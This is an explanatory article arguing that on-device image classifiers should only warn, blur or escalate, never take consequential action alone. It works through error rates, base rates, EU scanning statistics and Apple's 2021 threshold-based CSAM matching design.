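# Limiting on-device classifiers to filtering and escalation

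## What an on-device classifier is allowed to decide

A classifier is a program that assigns a category or score to an input, such as a photograph, a text message or a card payment. Most classifiers today are machine-learning models. Developers train them on many labelled examples, adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output fits the labels. An on-device classifier is stored and runs on the user's or operator's own equipment, such as a phone, a payment terminal or a car, rather than on a server in a data centre. Phones use such classifiers to blur nude pictures, and cars use them to spot pedestrians.

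Every classifier makes mistakes, and anyone who owns the device has a copy of the model and can take it apart. Engineers can try to make the model more accurate or hide it better, or they can leave it as it is and limit what its output can trigger. Under that limit, the classifier may sort cases, warn its user and pass doubtful cases on, but it may not close an account or report a person by itself. Here, a classifier's authority means the set of actions its output can trigger without anyone or anything else agreeing. A consequential decision is an action that seriously affects a person and is hard to reverse, such as a police report or the loss of an account. Escalation means passing a case to a stronger check, which may be a server, a human or a second test on the same device.

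### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers produce a score, usually between 0 and 1, rather than a plain yes or no. A higher score means the input looks more like what the developers trained the model to find. The designer then picks a threshold, the score at which the software treats an item differently.

SafetyCore, a system service that Google introduced on Android phones in November 2024, checks pictures for the Google Messages app, which blurs a picture and shows a warning when SafetyCore's model detects nudity. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) ran explicit and harmless images through the model. Some of its four output values rose above 0.5 for the explicit images, but none did for the harmless ones.

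A threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is an innocent item that the classifier flags, and a miss is a guilty one that it lets through. Suppose a nudity filter checks 1,000 photographs, of which 200 really show nudity (the counts are invented for illustration):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows nudity | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Does not | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

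The filter catches 180 of the 200 nude pictures, a recall of 90%. It also flags 40 of the 800 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 5%. Of the 220 pictures it flags, 180 are nude, a precision of about 82%. Raising the threshold might reduce the false positives from 40 to 8 but increase the misses from 20 to 60. As long as some harmless pictures score higher than some nude ones, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. Precision also depends on how common the target is, and when the target is very rare, most flags can be wrong even if the false positive rate is tiny.

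### Why the model sits on the device, and why it leaks

Companies run models on phones for several reasons. *SoK*, a survey of mobile model security (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026), lists privacy, speed and offline use. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) adds bandwidth and notes that rules in fields such as healthcare and finance often restrict sending sensitive data to outside servers. Companies also save money because the owner's phone does computing they would otherwise pay for. For a nudity filter, privacy is probably the most important reason, because a server-side version would have to receive every picture a child sends or gets.

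On-device models are weaker because, as Tsiatsikas and colleagues note, limited memory, energy and processing power restrict the type and complexity of model that a device can run. A company with both a phone model and a server model will therefore usually trust the server's answer more, which is some reason to use the phone model only for initial screening.

A designer should also assume that attackers will obtain the model's weights. The company ships the model to everyone who installs the software, so attackers can examine it on their own phones. Encrypting the file slows them down, but *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the app can't use the model without a readable copy in the device's memory. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined 1,468 apps with machine-learning models and found that 41% left them entirely unprotected. It also reports extracting models from 66% of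 the apps that did use protection. Those figures are old, and stronger protection exists. *TZ-LLM* (2025), for example, presents a design for running a language model inside an isolated part of the phone's processor. Tsiatsikas and colleagues write that such isolation makes attacks harder, but that numerous studies have found ways around it. Guyomard and colleagues recovered the SafetyCore model from a Google phone in 2025. Huang and colleagues caution that extraction remains "far from trivial" where developers use their own encryption and formats. That difficulty mostly limits how many people can extract a model, and one person who succeeds can share the copy with others.

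An attacker with a local copy of the classifier can privately test as many altered pictures as they like and send only the one that works. Someone attacking a model on a server has to send every attempt through the operator, who can count the attempts, slow them down or block the sender. The copy also exposes the model's internals, which helps the attacker a great deal. *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* reports that attacks built from the model itself succeeded about 89% of the time, against about 10% for attacks built from a similar stand-in. Huang and colleagues object that having the model is a long way from being able to exploit it, partly because users normally control what their own device takes in. This is less reassuring in messaging, where the sender picks the picture, and offers almost no reassurance when the phone's owner is the one trying to get something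 past the filter.

### A ladder of authority

The actions that a classifier might trigger can be put in rough order of how much they can hurt somebody.

1. Record. The software writes the result to a log on the device and does nothing else.
2. Warn the user. A message appears, and the person holding the device may carry on regardless.
3. Take a reversible local action, such as blurring a photo or pausing a payment. A tap, a passcode or a second attempt undoes it.
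4. Send the item, or data about it, to a server for a closer look. Someone other than the user now has it.
5. Restrict an account, so that the user loses access to messages, photos or money.
6. Report the person to the authorities.

Restricting an account and reporting a person are the consequential decisions on this list. Sending something to a server is a middle case. The user hasn't lost an account or been accused of anything, but once a stranger has looked at a private photograph, the loss of privacy can't be undone. A design that escalates freely may protect people from false reports and still greatly reduce their privacy.

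A classifier has authority over an action if no one else has to agree before the action is taken. If software files a police report as soon as a score passes 0.95, the classifier has authority over police reports. It doesn't have that authority if the score only sends the case to a person who looks at the evidence and can refuse to file, even though both cases may end with the same report. The principle is that the device can't take consequential actions alone. It can warn and blur on its own, and it can start a process that ends in a report, but something else has to agree before the report is filed.

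One reason for this is that the filter can flag harmless photographs by mistake, as it did with 40 in the table above. If it only blurs them, their owners can tap a button and carry on. But if it reports them to the police, some owners will face an investigation over a beach photo, and a later apology won't undo the harm. A designer can accept a 5% false positive rate for blurring, but the rate for police reports must be far lower.

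The other reason is that people can manipulate the classifier. Someone who has the model's weights can look for a harmless picture that it scores as forbidden, then send it to a person they want to get into trouble. Guyomard and colleagues describe attacks on SafetyCore that make explicit images pass and others that make harmless images trigger the blur. An unnecessary blur is a nuisance, but if the system closed accounts automatically, the recipient could lose their account.

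These reasons are separate, and removing one leaves the other. Better training lowers the rate of honest error on ordinary pictures, but attackers search for inputs on which the model fails, so a very good test result is little evidence of how the model will do against them. Even if a company somehow kept its weights secret forever, it would still have the 40 beach photographs. Limiting the classifier's authority reduces the damage from both kinds of false positive, but it doesn't help with misses. If someone alters a forbidden picture until it scores low, the device never escalates it to the stronger check.

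### Two features from one company

In August 2021, Apple published a threat review of two child-safety features, describing how they could fail or be abused (Apple, 2021). The two features sit at opposite ends of the ladder, so the review illustrates the principle well.

Communication Safety used a classifier in the Messages app on children's accounts if a parent switched it on. When a child was about to view or send a sexually explicit image, the phone warned them twice, each time asking whether they wanted to go ahead. For a child under 13 whose parents had opted in to notifications, the second warning added that going ahead would send the parents a notice. The notice did not contain the image, and if the child backed out, nobody learned that the warning had appeared. Apple received nothing in either case, and said the feature "never generates any reports for Apple or law enforcement."

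Apple argued that because no data left the device automatically or silently, the feature greatly reduced the risk from false positives and from adversarial attacks, which are inputs crafted to fool the classifier. The review describes the consequences of a wrong flag, which are the same whether the error is accidental or caused by an attack. A teenager who opens a misclassified picture sees something that isn't explicit. If the child is under 13, the parents may also get a notice, but the picture stays on the child's phone, so they can look at it and see that the classifier was wrong.

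The second feature, detection of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), could have ended at the top of the ladder. Apple planned to compare photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos with a database of known abuse images, using a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Apple would have required a set number of matches, then confirmation by a second, independent hash and by a human reviewer, before disabling the account and referring it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which works with law enforcement. The encryption would have prevented the phone from determining whether a picture had matched.

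Apple added these checks because of what a wrong match could lead to, not because hashing was the less reliable method. Looking for copies of known pictures is a narrower task than recognising nudity in new ones, yet Communication Safety, which had the broader task, relied on only two warnings.

Client-side scanning checks content on the user's device, usually before the device encrypts and sends it. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argued that such scanning can fail, be evaded and be abused, and that running it partly on the device does not make it the security feature its supporters claim. They had in mind scanning that reveals what it finds to government agencies, so their criticism applies much more strongly to CSAM detection than to a filter that sends no reports. It still raises a question about any limit on a classifier's authority, because the limit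 is itself software, and the company that wrote it can change it.

Communication Safety covered only images in Messages when it first appeared in iOS 15.2, and iOS 17 extended it to video and to other channels such as AirDrop, according to TidBITS's *Communication Safety Requires a Screen Time Password in Latest Systems* (2024). Apple now turns it on by default for users under 18. In June, Apple (2026) announced that the feature would also cover gore and violence, and Apple's newsroom (2026) gives 14 September as the release date for the new child-safety features.

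The phone now blurs a suspect picture before the child sees it, warns them and suggests ways to get help, including messaging an adult they trust. According to Apple's support page for parents, a teenager can still view the picture after confirming, but a child under 13 needs a parent to enter the Screen Time passcode, if the family has set one. In 2021 Apple proposed notifying parents, but it has since dropped that feature. It stated in 2024 that no sign of a detection leaves the device and that nobody, including the parents, is notified. Parents can now get an alert when someone enters their passcode on the child's device, but any use of the passcode triggers it, even if the child only wanted more time in a game.

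The classifier now checks for more things in more places than it did in 2021, but it can still take only reversible actions on the device. Those actions have become harder for young children to get past. After a wrong flag, a nine-year-old used to face two extra taps and perhaps an awkward conversation, but now has to find a parent.

A detection can reach the police only if the child chooses to report it. When the phone's classifier detects nudity in an iMessage or a FaceTime video call, it brings up a button that the child can use to report the sender. The picture goes to Apple for review only if the child makes a report. Apple may then act against the sender's account or forward the report to the authorities. Apple gives adults the same choice in a separate setting called Sensitive Content Warning.

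Governments may want devices to block images outright. In June 2026 the UK government announced plans to make companies such as Apple and Google block children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on phones and tablets (Help Net Security, *Apple expands what parents can block, approve, and limit*, 2026). It gave the companies three months to act or face legislation and fines. Adults would keep access after verifying their age. Signal, the maker of an encrypted messaging app, objected that this would require surveillance technology that scans what is on people's devices. Such a block need not send anything to a server, and it would still count as a local action on the ladder. But a teenager could no longer dismiss a mistaken flag and continue, and an adult might have to prove their age to open their own wrongly flagged photo.

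## How many innocent people a scan flags

The nudity filter in the table above had a precision of 82% largely because a fifth of the photographs it checked showed nudity. CSAM makes up a far smaller share of what people send each other, so a scan for it can flag more innocent pictures than illegal ones even with a tiny false positive rate.

### Working out precision

Precision depends on three numbers: the base rate *b*, which is the share of all items that really are what the classifier looks for; the recall *r*; and the false positive rate *f*. Suppose a company scans *N* items. Of these, *b* × *N* are guilty, and the classifier flags *r* × *b* × *N* of them. The remaining (1 − *b*) × *N* are innocent, and it flags *f* × (1 − *b*) × *N* of those. Precision is the number of guilty flags divided by the number of all flags, and *N* cancels out:

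precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. For the nudity filter it gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or 82%, as before. When the target is rare, 1 − *b* is almost 1, so the ratio of true to false flags is roughly *b* × *r* / *f*. If the false positive rate equals the base rate, about half the flags are wrong even when the classifier misses nothing.

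People who judge a test by intuition tend to ignore the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated it with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test is positive for 99 of the 100 who are sick and for 9,999 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

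Axelsson then applied the formula to software that searches a computer network's logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day and two break-ins that each left traces in ten records, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If the software caught every trace and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. Lowering recall to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, but raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to 2%. He concluded that false alarms, rather than missed break-ins, limit how useful the software is.

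He acknowledged that his inputs were guesses about a small installation, but the conclusion holds wherever the target is rare. He also believed that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm, though he did not test this. A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, points out that acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

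### A year of Microsoft's scanning

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) covers companies that voluntarily scan messages and email for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Microsoft told the Commission it processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified more than 26,000 as CSAM. That is 0.00027%, or about one item in 370,000, the same share as in 2023.

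These figures, like the other companies' figures below, come from scanning on the companies' servers. The same calculation applies to scanning on phones, but the rates may differ because a model on a phone may be less accurate, and the pictures people keep on their phones may contain a different share of CSAM from those they send.

Suppose that the 26,000 items were all the real cases and that the scan caught every one. The number of false alarms then depends only on the false positive rate:

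| False positive rate | False alarms in a year | False alarms per true case | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 960,000 | 37 | 2.6% |
| 1 in a million | 9,600 | 0.37 | 73% |
| 3 in 100 million | 288 | 0.01 | 98.9% |

A false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would be excellent for the nudity filter, but in this scan it would produce 37 false cases for each real one. The lowest rate in the table is about the rate Apple measured when it tested its photo hash.

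Nobody knows how many CSAM items passed through Microsoft's services, because the 26,000 are only the ones it identified. Even if the true number were twice that and the scan caught them all, precision at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would still be only about 5%.

Some tools may have much lower false positive rates than any in the table. The Commission cites an estimate of at most one false positive in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used perceptual hash. The estimate comes from the computer scientist Hany Farid's 2019 testimony to the US Congress. At that rate, scanning at Microsoft's 2024 volume would produce one false match about every five years.

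Yet Microsoft also told the Commission about reversed decisions involving 34 items. Chance matches between unrelated pictures could hardly explain that many. The Commission gives no reasons for the reversals, but someone may have added a harmless picture to the database of known images, for example, or two reviewers may have disagreed about whether a picture was illegal. The reversals suggest that a scan's error rate includes more than the chance of two different pictures matching.

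### What "99.9% accurate" leaves out

In statistics, accuracy usually means the share of all answers that are right. On Microsoft's traffic, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9997% accurate but would find no abuse.

When a company advertises 99.9% accuracy, a buyer can't tell what the figure measures. It may mean that the classifier correctly clears 99.9% of innocent items, so it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000. At Microsoft's volume, that rate would produce 9.6 million false alarms, about 370 for every real case. Or it may mean that 99.9% of flagged items are real cases, which would make the classifier extraordinarily good.

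The Commission's own report uses "accuracy" in more than one way. It gives an accuracy of 87% for the grooming detector at Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, and explains that moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 flagged cases, which is the detector's precision. It also gives an accuracy of 92% for machine-learning methods of detecting grooming. That figure comes from a meta-analysis by Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues, who define accuracy as the overall correctness of a model's predictions.

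The Commission also states that Thorn, an organisation that makes detection software, can set its classifier to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". But 99% precision implies that rate only if CSAM makes up about 9% of the scanned items, or more if the classifier misses some of it. A collection of suspicious files might contain that much, but ordinary email doesn't. On Microsoft's traffic, a 0.1% false positive rate would give a precision of about 0.3%. Reaching 99% precision there would require a false positive rate of just under 3 in 100 million.

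### Items, accounts and reports

Error rates per picture also understate the risk to a person, because people have many pictures. If the false flag rate is one in a million per photo, someone with 10,000 photos has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag. Among 100 million such people, nearly a million would have an innocent photo flagged.

This calculation assumes that errors fall at random, which they often don't. If a parent takes ten nearly identical pictures on a beach, the classifier may flag all ten, producing ten false flags but only one wrongly flagged person. Conversely, a single joke picture that is wrongly flagged can implicate everyone who forwards it.

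The share of flagged items that are errors can differ from the share of flagged accounts that are innocent. According to the Commission's report, Google's hash matching flagged 1,834 items on its messaging and email services in the EU in 2024, and human reviewers rejected 10 of them, or 0.54%. The other 1,824 items led to 508 reports about 503 accounts. If the ten rejected items came from ten other accounts, then ten of the 513 flagged accounts were innocent, or about 2%. If they all came from one other account, the share was about 0.2%. If they came from accounts that also held real CSAM, no innocent account was flagged.

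All three cases are consistent with an item error rate of 0.54%. For a decision about an account or a police report, the number of innocent people flagged is more useful than that rate, but the Commission's report doesn't include it.

### What the companies' error figures measure

EU rules require the companies to publish error figures, but the companies calculated them in different ways for 2023 and 2024:

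| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flagged items that reviewers rejected, as a share of flagged items |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action, as a share of flagged cases |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of items Meta acted on |

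LinkedIn reported no appeals and no reversals, and Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate.

Google and Yubo divided the false flags by the items or cases their systems had flagged, so their figures are the share of flags that were wrong. If that share is 0.54%, precision is 99.46%. None of these figures is a false positive rate, which is the number of false flags divided by the number of innocent items scanned.

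LinkedIn once supplied enough data to calculate both the share of flags that were wrong and the share of innocent items that were flagged. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), LinkedIn processed 8 million images and videos from the EU in the second half of 2021. It reviewed 75 files as potential CSAM and confirmed 31. If automated tools flagged all 75, then 44 flags were wrong, which is 59% of the flags but only about 5.5 in a million of the innocent items. Defenders and critics of the scan could therefore each cite an accurate figure that supports their side.

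Comparing the companies with each other is also risky. Google's figures cover copies of known images, while Yubo's cover new images and grooming, where the software has to classify material nobody has labelled before. A higher error share at Yubo may therefore reflect a harder task rather than worse engineering. The Commission also notes that a company may deliberately set its tool to miss less and leave human reviewers to remove the extra false positives.

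Meta's figures are lower partly because they count only mistakes that a user appealed and Meta then corrected. Users appealed about 7% of Meta's actions in 2023, and Meta restored 4.6% of the items they appealed. If the other items were wrong as often, the true error share would be 4.6% rather than 0.32%. It is probably lower than 4.6%, since people with innocent pictures have more reason to appeal, but Meta's data aren't enough to determine it. The fall to 0.12% in 2024 could mean that Meta made fewer mistakes, or that a smaller share of its mistakes were appealed and corrected. The Commission warned in 2023 that reversal rates do not necessarily match the statistical definition of false positives.

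Some mistakes may have got past Google's reviewers and come to light only when the account's owner complained. Google restored 10 accounts after appeals in 2023 and 19 in 2024, while the share of hash matches that its reviewers rejected fell by half. The Commission doesn't know why Google restored these accounts. Nineteen would be nearly 4% of the 503 accounts Google reported in 2024, though the two counts may not cover the same accounts.

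The Commission concludes from all this that human reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm flagged material. Google's figures support that for known images. Yubo's support it less well, because about one flag in eight led to no action even in the better year. LinkedIn's reviewers rejected more files than they confirmed in 2021. The evidence that scans accurately match known images is much better than the evidence that they accurately recognize new ones.

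### Why police discard half the reports

German police figures look far worse. American companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which checks them and forwards them to police in the country where the suspected crime took place. The BKA (2025), Germany's federal criminal police office, received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and found 106,353 of them relevant under German criminal law, so 48% were not. For 2023, a Bundestag paper gives 89,336 relevant reports and the Commission's figures give a total of 180,287, so slightly more than half were not relevant.

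The BKA's July 2026 press release, *Keine Entwarnung*, puts the number of relevant reports in 2025 at more than 100,000 but does not give the total number of reports. Meister (2026) writes in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the BKA still receives more than 10,000 reports a month.

A report can be useless to the police even when the software made no mistake, so the 48% is not the classifiers' error rate. For example, a picture may correctly match a known image that is not criminal in the country receiving the report. Sweden similarly explained to the Commission that not all the reports it receives reflect crimes under Swedish law.

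Other reports concern real CSAM but contain too little information for the police to open an investigation. NCMEC classed 51% of its reports in 2022 as "informational" rather than "actionable", either because they lacked this information or because the picture had gone viral and many people had already reported it. According to heise's *Sexual abuse*, the BKA passed cases to the German states only 16,000 times in 2024, although it had found over 100,000 reports relevant. This may be partly because police merge reports about the same suspect.

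So the 48% isn't an estimate of classifier error, and the German figures don't show how much of it classifiers caused. It still matters for how much authority a classifier should have, because it shows that even a perfect detector of known pictures could send the police many reports about people who had broken no law, since a match doesn't establish that the picture's owner committed a crime.

A flag that counts as correct in a precision figure may also identify a child as the suspect. The BKA reports that minors made up about half the suspects in German cases involving child or youth pornography in 2025, and that many of them had filmed themselves or forwarded pictures without thinking.

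### Two checks in series

A common way to reduce false alarms is to require a second check to agree. Suppose a phone scans every picture and sends the ones it flags to a server, and the system treats a picture as suspect only if the server flags it too. Write *f*₁ and *r*₁ for the phone's false positive rate and recall, and *f*₂ and *r*₂ for the server's. If the two make their mistakes independently, then:

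combined false positive rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂

combined recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂

At Microsoft's volume, a phone check with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would send the server 23,400 correctly flagged pictures and 960,000 wrongly flagged ones. A server check with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would then keep 21,060 of the correctly flagged pictures and 960 of the wrongly flagged ones. Precision would rise from about 2% after the phone check to almost 96% after the server check.

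That result depends largely on the two models' errors being independent. The server checks only the innocent pictures that the phone has already flagged, and these may be unusually hard to classify. If developers trained both models on similar photographs, both may misclassify the same beach picture as abuse. If the server repeats one in five of the phone's mistakes, it flags 192,000 innocent pictures, and precision is only about 10%. If it repeats all of them, it flags all 960,000, and the second check removes no false positives. Without independence, the only guarantee is that the combined false positive rate won't exceed the lower of the two individual rates.

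To detect this problem, the developers would need to test the server model on the phone's false alarms. Testing it on ordinary photographs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the phone rarely flags them by mistake. The developers can also make shared mistakes less likely by using a different kind of check, such as comparing the picture's hash with those of known images and then having a person look at the picture.

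The second check also lowers recall. In the example, the system catches 81% of the pictures it should flag instead of 90%, so it misses 4,940 rather than 2,600. Recall falls slightly less if the two checks tend to miss the same pictures. It stays at 90% if they miss exactly the same ones, and falls to 80% if they miss entirely different ones. Adding a third independent check with 90% recall would reduce combined recall to about 73%.

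The second check also does not reduce the loss of privacy caused by the first. Even if the final list contains only 960 innocent pictures, the phones have already sent 960,000 innocent pictures to the server. If a human reviewer did the second check instead, that person would have to look at all of them.

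## Requiring several matches before anything is reported

A match threshold is the number of separate matches a system requires before it reveals or reports anything. Requiring several matches before anyone looks at a picture avoids much of the privacy loss that remains with a second check. If errors are independent and the false match rate is one in a million, someone with 10,000 photos has about a 1% chance of at least one false match, but only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of two or more and about a 1 in 6 million chance of three or more.

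Apple built its 2021 plan for finding CSAM in iCloud Photos around such a threshold, and published the protocol, its error figures and several outside assessments.

### From photo to sealed voucher

The phone would first have computed a perceptual hash, called NeuralHash, for each photo being uploaded to iCloud Photos. The software describes the image as a set of numbers and keeps a single bit for each, producing a short string of ones and zeros, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021). Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) shows a colour photo and its black-and-white copy with the same hash. NeuralHash tests only whether two pictures are versions of the same picture, so it can't recognise a new abuse image.

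Apple couldn't build the database of known images because NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally hold them, so child-safety organisations would have supplied the hashes. Apple would have kept only hashes submitted by at least two organisations working under different governments. This was meant to stop a single organisation from adding an unrelated picture, by mistake or under pressure. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* objects that two governments could agree to add each other's pictures.

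Apple would then have blinded the hashes (scrambled them with a secret number) and shipped the table in the operating system of every phone. Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), in *The Apple PSI System*, describe how a phone could use a table it can't read. PSI stands for private set intersection, a way for two parties to find the items they have in common without showing each other the rest.

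The protocol turns each hash *x* into a point *H*(*x*) on an elliptic curve. Software can add such points and multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the multiplier from the result. Apple's servers keep a secret multiplier α. For a database hash *x*, the table on the phone contains *P* = α·*H*(*x*). The phone also receives *L* = α·*G*, where *G* is a standard public point.

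When the owner uploads a photo with hash *y*, the phone takes the entry *P* from the place where *y* would be if the database contained it. (Each hash has two possible places, so the phone does this twice.) It picks two random numbers, β and γ, and computes:

*Q* = β·*H*(*y*) + γ·*G*

*S* = β·*P* + γ·*L*

The phone uses *S* to lock an encrypted record, which Apple called a safety voucher. It sends the voucher and *Q* to the server, but not *S*. The server multiplies *Q* by α and gets β·α·*H*(*y*) + γ·*L*. If the photo matches, α·*H*(*y*) equals *P*, so the result is *S* and the server can open the voucher's outer layer. If the photo doesn't match, the result is an unrelated point and the server can't open the voucher.

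The phone can't tell these two cases apart. It doesn't have α, so it can't check whether *P* came from the photo's hash. It produces a voucher of the same length for every photo, and the server never sends back a result. Apple concluded that the device "will not – and cannot – report violating users to any entity, including Apple." Because the phone never had a result, it couldn't even record one on the ladder of authority.

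Hiding the result also protects the database. Bhowmick and colleagues point out that a user who could see whether the number of matches changed could add test pictures to learn what the database contains. In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, an assessment that Apple published, Forsyth (2021) adds that offenders would get no feedback on which abuse images they could safely upload.

### Splitting the key into shares

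The outer layer contains a visual derivative of the picture, such as a low-resolution copy, which the phone has separately encrypted with a key specific to the account. The voucher also contains one share of that key. The server can recover the key and view the derivative only if it collects enough shares, a technique called threshold secret sharing.

Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two shares must be enough to recover it. The phone picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and puts one point from the line in each voucher as its share: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Anyone with two of these points can draw the line and read off the 7. Someone who has only (2, 13) can draw a line from it to any number on the vertical axis, so they can't tell what the key is.

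The phone would use a parabola to require three shares and a curve of degree 30 to require 31. The real system does this arithmetic in a finite number system, where values wrap around, so that too few shares reveal nothing about the key.

Apple set the threshold at 30. In the protocol by Bhowmick and colleagues, the server needs one share more than the threshold, so the 31st match would have let Apple's servers open every matching voucher in the account, but none of the others.

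If the same iCloud photo is on someone's phone and tablet, both devices produce the same share, and the photo counts once. If the owner imports the same file twice, iCloud gives the copies different identifiers, and they count twice. Bhowmick and colleagues say that a mechanism outside the protocol deals with such duplicates, but they don't describe it.

### Hiding the count

Even without the key, the server could have counted the vouchers that opened at the outer layer, so Apple would have known that one customer had four matches and another had none. To prevent this, the phone would occasionally have replaced a real voucher with a synthetic one, which always opened at the outer layer but contained a dummy share. Below the threshold, the server could not have distinguished synthetic vouchers from real matches. Once there were enough real matches, a mathematical pattern in their vouchers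 would have let the server separate them from the synthetic ones.

Apple's protocol reveals some information about an account's photos even below the threshold, although Apple claimed that its servers would learn nothing. If six vouchers open, the server can determine that the account has at most six matches and which six photos they could be. Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge that other protocols hide even this, but say those don't meet Apple's strict limits on communication and performance. Apple didn't say how many synthetic vouchers each account would have, only that the number would be proportional to the threshold. Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions* describes this part of the design as fundamentally flawed in practice.

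### After the threshold

An account that passed the threshold would still have faced two checks. Apple's servers would first have compared the visual derivatives with the known images using a second, independent perceptual hash, which was meant to reject harmless pictures that someone had altered to match NeuralHash. Educated Guesswork notes that this works only if the second hash stays secret, since an attacker who had both hashes might create a picture that matched both. The second hash would have been easier to keep secret than NeuralHash because it was to run only on servers, and Apple could have replaced it without updating any phones.

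Human reviewers would then have looked at the derivatives. Apple would have asked them to decide whether the pictures showed CSAM, not whether they matched the database, which the reviewers couldn't see. If a government had managed to insert a political cartoon, a reviewer would have seen that it wasn't CSAM and sent the case to Apple's engineers. If the reviewers had confirmed CSAM, they would have disabled the account and reported it to NCMEC, and the owner could have appealed.

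A reviewer could stop a mistaken report, but couldn't start one against an account below the threshold, because its pictures were still encrypted.

### Where the number 30 comes from

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photographs that weren't CSAM and found three false matches. It then assumed a higher rate of one in a million and chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. The assumed rate is about 33 times the measured one, though Apple described this safety margin as two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100.

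Three false matches are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the test photos were a random sample of what people upload, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.6 to 9 false matches per 100 million photos. The assumed rate is about 11 times the top of that range, so it leaves ample room for sampling error.

The Poisson distribution describes how many rare, independent events to expect. If a library has *N* photos and each has a probability *p* of a false match, the expected number of false matches is λ = *N* × *p*, and the probability of at least *m* is:

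P(at least *m*) = the sum, for *k* = *m*, *m* + 1, *m* + 2 and so on, of λ^*k* × e^(−λ) / *k*!

With a million photos and Apple's assumed rate, λ is 1. The chance of at least 14 false matches is then about 4.5 in a trillion, and the chance of at least 15 is about 0.3 in a trillion, so 15 matches are enough. The same calculation for other libraries gives:

| Photos in the library | Matches needed at the assumed rate (1 in a million) | Matches needed at the measured rate (3 in 100 million) |
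|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 million | 15 | 6 |
| 5.8 million | 31 | 9 |

Educated Guesswork remarked that anyone could use Apple's figures to work out the library size the company had assumed, but didn't do the calculation. Requiring 30 matches is enough for libraries of up to about 5.8 million photos, and requiring 31 is enough up to about 6.2 million. Someone who took 100 photos a day would need almost 160 years to reach 5.8 million. This fits Apple's statement that it assumed every library was larger than the largest real one.

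The threshold matters even when the error rate is very low, because people upload so many pictures. Open Privacy cites WhatsApp's 2017 figure of 4.5 billion photos a day. At Apple's measured rate, that many photos would produce about 135 false matches a day, and all of them would need review if the system acted on single matches. Under Apple's rule, nearly all of them would stay locked because they would be in different accounts.

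Open Privacy also points out that the error rate depends on the size of the database, which Apple didn't disclose. Each added hash is another chance for an innocent photo to match, so doubling the database would roughly double the rate. The factor of 33 leaves limited room for the database to grow.

### When false matches come in groups

For an ordinary library, the chance of 31 independent false matches is far below one in a trillion, so almost all of the remaining risk comes from matches that aren't independent.

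Nearly identical photos, like the ten beach pictures in the earlier example, will probably match together, because NeuralHash is designed to give similar pictures the same hash. If someone's 10,000 photos come in groups of ten, and each group matches as a whole or not at all, four groups would have to match before anything is reported. At Apple's assumed rate, the chance of that is about 4 in 100 trillion, which is still within its one-in-a-trillion limit. If the photos come in groups of 40, one matching group is enough, and the chance rises to about 1 in 4,000. These group sizes are invented, and Apple's undescribed mechanism for duplicates might have prevented this problem by counting each hash only once. Without something like it, the one-in-a-trillion figure doesn't hold for people who keep long bursts of photos.

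An unusual collection can cause the same problem even without duplicates. Open Privacy complains that Apple revealed almost nothing about its 100 million test photos, and that a hash may not work equally well on every type of picture. Suppose a certain kind of medical scan falsely matches once in 1,000 times. If the test photos included only 1,000 such scans, they would have produced about one false match, which would be consistent with the three Apple found. But a clinic that stored 30,000 of them would expect 30 false matches and have nearly an even chance of passing the threshold.

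Apple separately tested NeuralHash on about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography, an obvious risk for false matches, and found none. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 in a million, which is higher than the rate Apple assumed. Even at that rate, someone with 100,000 such pictures would have fewer than one false match on average, so a threshold of 30 protects them well.

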